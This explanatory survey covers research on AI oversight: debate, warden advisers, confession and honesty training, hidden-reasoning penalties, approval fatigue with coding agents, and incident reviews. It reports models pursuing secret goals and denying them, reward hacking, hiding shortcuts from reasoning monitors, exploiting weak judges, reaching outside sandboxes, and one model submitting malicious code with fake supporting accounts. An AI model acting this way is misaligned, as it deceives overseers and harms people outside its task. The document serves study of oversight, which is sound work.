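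Accuracy in judging a claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate about it, and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among people who questioned a consultant. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, it also had only about 90 members, so its final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. The result is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but weak evidence that people can rely on their judgement afterwards.

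When the judges were AI models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew most of the facts already.

Consultancy can also make people more confident in wrong answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate.

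#### Critics of code and logic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges everything the debaters could see. One AI solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher after hearing both the solver and the critic than after hearing the solver alone. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

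In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, neither was true. One of those judges, a small version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, worked through the solution itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic. With a critic, that fell to at most 31%, and the judge summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the hidden-passage results and suggests that a critic has to contribute skill or information the judge lacks.

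One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed little. On the programming problems, using a second consultant still did worse than debate, because it added advocacy without an independent check.

#### Training with an opponent

None of the models in these experiments had been trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do so on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct answers.

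The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but can also cut out explanations the judge needs.

### An adviser that watches the conversation

A third party can help without arguing for the opposite answer. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people talk to an AI while making decisions such as which candidate to hire or how much file access to give a coding agent. In half of the conversations the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Some participants had a warden, a second, weaker AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block anything.

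The AI with a hidden goal achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The drop was 38 to 45 percentage points in three scenarios, but only 19 points in the hiring scenario, where it was not statistically significant. The warden also made people less likely to follow good advice from an honest AI, by 8.6 points on average. Some of this caution was sensible, as when a coding agent had a good reason to ask for a folder and people with a warden often offered it specific files instead.

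If following bad advice and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, these figures imply that a warden is worthwhile when more than about 20% of conversations involve a manipulative AI. If following bad advice is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

In simulations with AI models in place of the people, the manipulative AI succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. Even a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting reduced this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. However, single AI models predicted people's behaviour poorly, and telling the simulated targets to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some wardens did.

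The participants could read the main facts, such as the candidates' profiles, so a warden could notice when the AI was pushing them towards a choice those facts didn't support. The warden had access only to the conversation. If a coding agent recommended the login rewrite without mentioning the race condition, a warden would have to read the codebase to notice the omission.

### From a hidden story to an agent's observations

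A story stays the same during an experiment, both debaters have all of it, and software can check any quotation against it. The researchers also make sure that one of the two answers is right and that one debater argues for it. Someone overseeing an agent at work may have none of these advantages.

The login code is close to a fixed text, since it will still be there tomorrow and anyone with access can quote it. But a server may never repeat an earlier response, and an agent that has overwritten a file cannot show what was in it. If the agent also writes the log, it can leave out error messages, and a quotation can then match the log exactly but still give a false account of what happened. In that case, the overseer is in the same position as the judges who heard only arguments.

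Random spot checks have similar requirements. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person can count them as evidence. In their example, an organiser tests an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If she picks one of *J* requirements at random and checks it against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/*J*, however clever the AI is. Checking 10 of 100 requirements would find a single conflict 10% of the time. The guarantee depends on records that the AI cannot change and on a known chance that each check exposes a false claim. Neither exists for an event that only the agent saw and that left no trace.

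#### A second agent with its own access

A second agent could provide some of the missing information. For the login rewrite, it would read the codebase and earn a reward for finding real faults. It could show an engineer the faulty lines, or run a test in which a simulated user fails to log in, which the executive would understand too. It would have to get the code directly, because if the first agent chose the files, it would control what the second could find. For events that leave no record, the second agent would have to be watching when they happened.

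How much this helps depends on whether the agents miss the same faults. Suppose 30% of rewrites are harmful, each agent misses the fault in 30% of those, and neither raises false alarms. The table shows what the executive should conclude when no agent reports a fault.

| Who checks the rewrite | Harmful rewrites that get through | Chance of harm after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 30% | 11% |
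| Two agents, independent misses | 9% | 4% |
| Two agents, two thirds of each one's misses in a shared blind spot | 21% | 8% |
| Two agents, identical misses | 30% | 11% |

An executive who assumes the agents are independent will estimate the risk at about half its true level if their blind spots partly overlap. If the blind spots are identical, the second agent provides only false reassurance. Debate doesn't solve this, because an agent can't expose a fault it can't see, even if it would gain from doing so. Two agents that both want the rewrite to go ahead could also both stay silent about a fault they do see, unless they care more about the reward for exposing it.

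Shared blind spots are likely when both agents are copies of one model, as in many debate experiments. The October 2026 study found a similar problem among judges. When the researchers gave most members of a same-model panel the same false belief, voting preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed-model panels from 58% to 64%, but did not improve the accuracy of same-model panels. The judges on the mixed panels also had different assigned personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models alone.

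*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which two AIs look for the point on which they disagree and may change their minds. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. The paper uses the term "agreement trap" for cases where both AIs settle on the same wrong answer. The researchers used only questions on which the AIs initially disagreed and at least one was right, so the results do not cover cases where both start with the same mistake. They also assumed that the AIs were generally honest.

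An overseer could estimate how much two agents' blind spots overlap by planting known faults and counting how many both agents miss. The estimate covers only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. If the first agent was alone when something happened, the overseer needs either a record that the agent could not alter or for the agent to confess what it did.

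## Experiments on models that report on themselves

A confession is most valuable when only the model saw what happened, but then nobody can check it. Developers can reward honest reports in the cases they can check and hope that the model is also honest in the cases they can't. But this training could instead produce a model that reports whatever its checker would believe, something like the human simulator in the diamond example. Since late 2025, several groups have tested how far honesty carries over.

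### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains how Joglekar and colleagues at the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. The model first answers the user, and the developers train that answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. A system message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists every instruction it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers comparing this to an anonymous tip line that pays culprits to turn themselves in.

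In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count carefully, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which OpenAI describes as a trick to fool the grader. In its confession, it reported that the counts were wrong.

The researchers tested the model on tasks that tempt it to cheat, scheme, break instructions or make things up. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of its answers. This is a share of all answers, so the share of misbehaviour that it failed to confess is higher. That share would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

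During training, the judge had no labels showing whether the model had complied. OpenAI wanted a method that works without them, because a developer who knew that a model had broken a rule could penalise the violation directly. The judge rewarded confessions that were complete and backed by evidence. In the tests, the researchers knew which misbehaviour each task might provoke, and a different judge checked whether the confession mentioned it.

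In one experiment, a weak, easily fooled model judged both the answers and the confessions. The model in training learned to exploit this judge in its answers, which received higher scores even as a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. But its confessions improved until it admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is an easier way to satisfy a judge than inventing a consistent false story. The researchers did not repeat this run without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the reward caused.

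The explanation fits the letter better than it fits the login rewrite. Anyone can count the words in a sentence, so a false claim about them is risky. But a coding agent that has found a race condition can hide it with one sentence saying it found no faults, and it needs no supporting story. A judge who hasn't read the code has no evidence against that claim.

It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest. Even before the training, GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well when the researchers asked it to. They found no deliberate omissions among the failed confessions they examined, before or after training. Almost all the failures after training came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. The training may mainly have made its reports more thorough, which is useful but does not show what a model would confess if it had a reason to hide something.

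### Admitting mistakes on easy questions

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 ordinary tasks, each with a secret goal that it was told to keep confidential. In one task, it booked flights for conference visitors but secretly chose only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether it had a secret goal, it always said no.

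The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant gave a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them it told the truth when the user asked whether its answer had been correct. None of these conversations involved a secret goal. After fine-tuning, the model almost always admitted to its secret goal when it had one, and falsely claimed to have one no more than 1% of the time. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when the researchers gave it a harmless cover story to use. It still pursued the secret goals as successfully as before.

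Honesty about facts that anyone can check carried over to instructions that the questioner could not see, but only under certain conditions. When Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its secret goals in any task. GPT-4.1 was already about 99% accurate in judging such answers, so the training had almost no dishonesty to correct until the model was taught to give false answers, which lowered that accuracy to 72%. A developer therefore seems to need examples in which the model would otherwise lie, and has to be able to recognise them.

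The labels also have to match what the model believes. In another version, the researchers used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained it to give the factually correct verdict on its answers, but much of it came back when they trained it to give the false verdict it believed.

This is awkward for an overseer who knows less than her agent, because she labels reports according to her own beliefs. If she marks a true warning about the login code as false, she trains the agent to contradict what it knows. In the experiment, the labels were right and the model was wrong, but training could plausibly do the same damage when the labels are wrong and the model is right.

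The secret goals were also unusually easy to report, because they were written in the model's instructions. A model may be unable to describe a goal that it picked up in training. The order to conceal the goals was also an instruction, so the model may have made some of the confessions because it had become less obedient. After fine-tuning, it followed its system instructions over conflicting requests from users 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience contributed to the result but was not the main cause.

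### Models built to lie

Wang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested honesty training on a wider range of dishonest models, including some that had learned to lie through training. They used 32 such models, according to the safety research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*. The best method was to fine-tune a model to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception, using examples unrelated to the tests. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%, the best result of any combination. A model that had learned to lie about one subject therefore lied less after honesty training on others.

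Wang and colleagues also trained models to be honest inside a specially tagged part of their output, which is close to OpenAI's idea of a separate confession. Training with the tags worked no better than general honesty training, and the models told the same lies inside them.

*Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* argues that some of the gains Wang and colleagues found could be inflated. The post examines a model trained to obey hidden instructions encoded in the user's message. After self-report fine-tuning, the model often stopped obeying these instructions but still claimed to obey them. A test that counts such claims as honest confessions therefore rewards false reports.

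Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using models that weren't built for a lying test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried honesty techniques on models that their developers had censored. None removed every false answer.

### A reporter that stays off while the model works

Confession training and self-report fine-tuning change the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) put the honest reporter in a separate set of weights, called an adapter, which they kept switched off while the model answered. They then switched the adapter on, asked for a review that ended in a pass or fail, and deleted the review before the conversation continued. The reporter can't change the main model's answers, so developers can make it as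 suspicious as they like without making the model less useful.

Training this reporter required examples of misbehaviour that the answers alone did not reveal. Dietz and colleagues gave a model the same task under two sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and the other encouraged a particular fault, for example by telling the model to be kind when it reviewed an essay. The AI that wrote the training reviews knew which instructions had produced each answer. Because an outside reader would not have known this, the reporter was less likely to simply learn to predict what such a reader would think.

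They tested the method on a copy of an Anthropic test model based on Llama 3.3. The test model had learned to exploit invented biases in its reward model and to deny doing so. For example, it added the population of any country it mentioned.

| Who reviews the answers | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The test model | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
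| The test model with the honest reporter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

An ordinary Llama model identified nearly half of the exploiting answers just by reading them, so visible clues could explain part of the reporter's success. But the reporter often named the invented bias, which an outsider could not have known. It was also honest about new kinds of misbehaviour. A version trained without any examples about exploiting rewards did just as well, averaging 96% accuracy.

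Fabricated statistics were an exception, as the reporter was very bad at detecting them unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case it has no hidden knowledge for the reporter to reveal.

Half of the answers in the main test were exploiting ones. If only 1% were, only about one in six "fail" verdicts would be correct at the same error rates, so an overseer would still have to investigate each one. An automated attacker found ways to make the reporter pass harmful answers, on average within four attempts against the standard prompts. The guarantee that the reporter can't affect the main model no longer holds if developers train the main model on the reporter's verdicts.

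### Advisers with an interest in the answer

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested what models report when their interests differ from the receiver's. The task is the server example with a model as the adviser. The model sees a number between 0 and 1, and its instructions reward it most when the receiver picks a number that exceeds this one by a fixed bias. Cheap-talk theory therefore predicts vague messages.

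The researchers ran the test on eight models and collected 39,569 messages. They left one model, Llama 3.3, out of the averages because it often broke the format. The table shows how much the messages revealed, on a scale where 1 means they revealed everything.

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
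| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models usually stated the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12, a model that saw 0.40 would tend to report 0.52. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the number. Even a receiver who takes the report at face value is off by only 0.12. That is a squared loss of 0.014, compared with an average of 0.035 in the best two-message equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

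The models were able to be vague. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. But the models had nothing to gain from vagueness, because the researchers modelled a receiver who had learned from many messages how to interpret each one, and a model does best with such a receiver by revealing the number. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

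An overseer who doesn't know her agent's bias can't subtract it from the report. Whether the inflated figure is a lie is also debatable, since a bare number can be read as a request as well as a claim.

### When a grader punishes the report

A model's written reasoning also works as a reporting channel if an overseer can read it. In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts depend on what a model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). These figures come from a small training run that did not contribute to any released model.

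Over the run, words about hacking the task became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often.

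If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80, while the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the model's words would have seen a large improvement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

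Training may teach a model to hide cheating in its reasoning even if the reasoning is left out of the reward. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which models could complete a task only by cheating. Researchers penalised any mention of reading the test's code in the final output, but not in the reasoning. The share of reasoning in which a monitor could spot the cheating fell from about 80% to about 10%, while the models still succeeded more than 95% of the time. The models had learned not to mention the cheating in their output, and this spread to their reasoning. It could presumably spread to a confession too, although OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge showed the opposite.

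*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) finds that training a model against a lie detector can produce either honesty or lies that the detector misses. Honesty is more likely if the detector catches most lies and the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The paper reports that with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, 95% of answers were deceptive when there was no penalty for departing from the original behaviour, and as few as 25% were when the penalty was strong.

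### What an overseer can do with a confession

An overseer gains nothing from confessions she never acts on, but punishing them gives the agent a reason to stop confessing. Suppose a shortcut earns an agent 1 point. Spot checks catch 10% of unreported shortcuts, and the agent loses 5 points each time it is caught, so it loses an average of 0.5 points per unreported shortcut. It will confess only if the penalty for confessing is below 0.5 points, but then it still gains more than 0.5 points by taking the shortcut and confessing.

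The penalty for confessing would have to be more than 1 point to deter the shortcut. The agent would then confess only if hiding the shortcut lost it even more, so the spot checks would deter the shortcut on their own. For an agent that weighs rewards like this, punishing confessions adds nothing to deterrence.

Confessions are still useful as information. A developer who learns about a shortcut can repair the faulty test that allowed it, discard the result or postpone a release. None of this has to lower the agent's reward, though the agent may not want some of it to happen. OpenAI's method protects the model's reward in training, but an agent that wants the login rewrite to go ahead still loses something if its confession leads the executive to block it.

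A developer can also reward silence without penalising any confession, by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that confesses least. That version may be the best behaved, or it may be the least candid.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would keep confessing when confession has consequences. Li and colleagues questioned their model after it had finished the task, when a confession could no longer stop it from pursuing the secret goal.

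### Not knowing, not saying and misleading

An agent that doesn't report a fault may not have noticed it. Or it may have noticed it but not mentioned it, perhaps because nobody asked or because training discouraged such remarks. It may also be keeping quiet so that the overseer approves the rewrite. Better reporting can help only if the agent knows about the fault, and only an agent that is trying to mislead is likely to look for ways around a new reporting rule.

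*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressuring it to answer differently. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used this and other methods to collect about 200,000 examples of truthful and deceptive answers. When they had GPT-5 check the labels, about a quarter changed, which shows how hard it is to tell a lie from confusion.

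In one experiment, a star next to an answer led models to choose that answer even when it was wrong. The models then gave plausible reasons that did not mention the star. The process that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. If so, the omission is not concealment, although it looks like it, and training can't teach the model to report that reason.

Hopkins and colleagues trained models to answer the question "did you lie?" On the kinds of lie included in training, the chance that a model rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful answer rose from 60% to 95%. On other kinds, the chance was only 70% to 75%. Models also did better when they judged a transcript as if another AI had written it. This approach helps with lies that the transcript exposes, but not with lies about events that only the agent saw.

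A model that makes false statements may also believe them. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that this possibility hasn't been ruled out for many of the models used to test lie detectors. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, now believe it is green, or produce the words by reflex. They surveyed seven families of trained models and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They therefore built 13 models whose written reasoning shows what they believe.

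| Experiment | Did the model know? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Confessions | Often not, when it failed to confess | Whether it would admit something it wanted to hide |
| Self-report fine-tuning | Yes, the goal was in its instructions | Whether it would reveal a goal of its own |
| Split Personality Training | Often, since the reporter named invented biases | Whether its earlier denials were lies or reflexes |
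| Adviser benchmark | Yes, it saw the number | Whether it inflated the number to mislead |
| Google's penalty run | Unclear for any given shortcut | Whether it noticed the shortcuts it didn't mention |

Researchers can test for an intent to mislead by changing what the agent stands to gain and seeing whether its report changes. Of these five, only the adviser benchmark did this directly, and the reported number rose with the bias. The same test would work for the login rewrite. Researchers could plant a race condition, give one copy of the agent a reason to want the rewrite and another a reason to oppose it, and ask both what they found. If only the copy that opposed the rewrite mentioned the fault, and the logs showed that both had read the faulty lines, the other copy's silence would be unlikely to come from ignorance.

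## What agents in use show

People who supervise a coding agent at work usually don't know what an honest report from it would contain, as researchers do when they plant a race condition. Data from real use therefore mostly records how often supervisors approved an action, interrupted the agent or answered its questions. Much of the public data comes from Anthropic and concerns its coding agent, Claude Code.

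### What a 97% approval rate means

With manual permissions, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

An approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention, because a high rate is consistent with both a good agent and an inattentive user. Suppose a user should refuse 3 of every 100 requests. If she refuses exactly those 3, she approves 97%. A user who refuses 3 at random has the same approval rate, but on average she approves 97% of the requests she should refuse.

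To tell these apart, Anthropic needed requests that it knew were bad. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumed this kind of decline in its model of reviewers. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker and less careful from the start, which could explain some of the drop.

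These testers had the information they needed, because the dangerous command was on the screen. The refusal rate would presumably be even lower for a request like the login rewrite, where the danger is not visible.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by being careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the new default in its product. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

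| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Keeping human approval as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The study of dangerous commands doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones.

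Anthropic also used a model to grade some real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

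#### Where users do exercise judgement

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A user can compare a plan with what she wants, which she knows better than the agent does. She may reject it because she prefers a different design, not because she has found a danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans. But it shows that the same people who approve nearly every command will reject a proposal when they can judge it.

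A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. 62% of users have at some point either switched off these checks or told Claude Code to stop asking for permission to run shell commands.

Auto mode could make the remaining requests more informative. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, so a request is more likely to mean that something is wrong. Requests would then be more like the warnings in Tong's warehouse example. The study did not test whether users read requests that way.

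The classifier can also lack information. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then improved it mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch, but a person who didn't know what that role allowed could easily have approved it.

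### Who stops the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

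Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That would be a reasonable strategy, especially since step-by-step approvals seem to catch little. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and those who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it. An interruption also shows only that the user noticed something, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how much users miss.

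Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and the difference grows as tasks become more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

The reasons for stopping suggest who was missing information. Claude itself sorted them, from 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

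| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
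| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In most of these stops, as in the original off-switch game, the user has something the agent lacks, such as a preference, a test result or a password. Warning the user about a hazard the agent has found is not a common reason for stopping, although some warnings may be counted under approval or the choice of approaches. Frequent questions are therefore good evidence that an agent seeks information from its user, but weak evidence that it volunteers what it knows.

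Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are thousands, but agents seem most likely to mislead people on hard tasks.

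### Misleading the person who approves the work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) rates each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and what it did to conceal this, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

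METR drew these incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and cheating in its own tests. The incidents show that such behaviour is common on hard tasks, but not how common it is in ordinary work.

The best-documented case of 2026 involves a person in almost the same position as the executive. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

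According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer could read the proposed change and the messages supporting it, but only Mythos 5 had the information that would have mattered most, which was that the supporters were all the same AI.

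UK AISI identified the incident that month, found that it had caused no real-world harm, and published a first report in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The runs were part of a hacking test with the safeguards removed, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the model would take such actions for an ordinary user.

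#### What the model believed

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out why the model had attacked. Mythos 5 often concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

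The model could reach the right answer, so simple ignorance is a poor explanation. But it may not have had that answer in mind while it worked, since a direct question may prompt it to consider something it would otherwise have overlooked. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though they were less prominent than in Mythos 5.

An overseer who reads the model's reasoning would see what looks like an honest mistake. If she accepts the stated reason, she may revise the instructions to clarify which people are real, but the model may keep attacking for whatever reason it did before. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could therefore make monitoring harder.

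In another test, UK AISI had accidentally made a hacking task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. A security alert revealed what it was doing. Jason Lemkin learned that his Replit agent was wrong about the rollback by recovering the data himself. In both cases, people learned the truth from something other than the agent's account. A user whose agent keeps quiet about a race condition has no alert and no reason to investigate, at least until customers complain.

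### Incidents that nobody counted

Even a developer with full transcripts can easily miss some incidents, as Anthropic's search for one type shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

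Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

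The wider search is fairly reassuring about break-ins, because a program can look for the traces they leave, but a false report to a user leaves no such trace. Like the wardens, a reviewer looking for a race condition that the agent hadn't mentioned would need the code as well as the transcript.

Counts of misreporting depend on what the less informed party notices. Suppose agents misreport in 2% of sessions and users notice one case in ten. The recorded rate is 0.2%. If a new model misreports twice as often but users notice only one case in twenty, the recorded rate is still 0.2%. Similarly, a falling rate could mean that the model has become more honest or more convincing. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that training can make a model more convincing.

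UK AISI describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. It estimated how much the monitor misses by running it on examples that people had already identified. This corrects for kinds of cheating that people recognise, but not for kinds that neither people nor the monitor can detect. A model's confessions could reveal some of those, if the model is honest when nobody can check.

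### From tests to use

Because the record of incidents is incomplete, developers also rely on tests to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of Anthropic's alignment tests. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour.

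In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But their main reason was the models' limited abilities, rather than evidence that Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

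The reviewers also had limited information, because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing. Still, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

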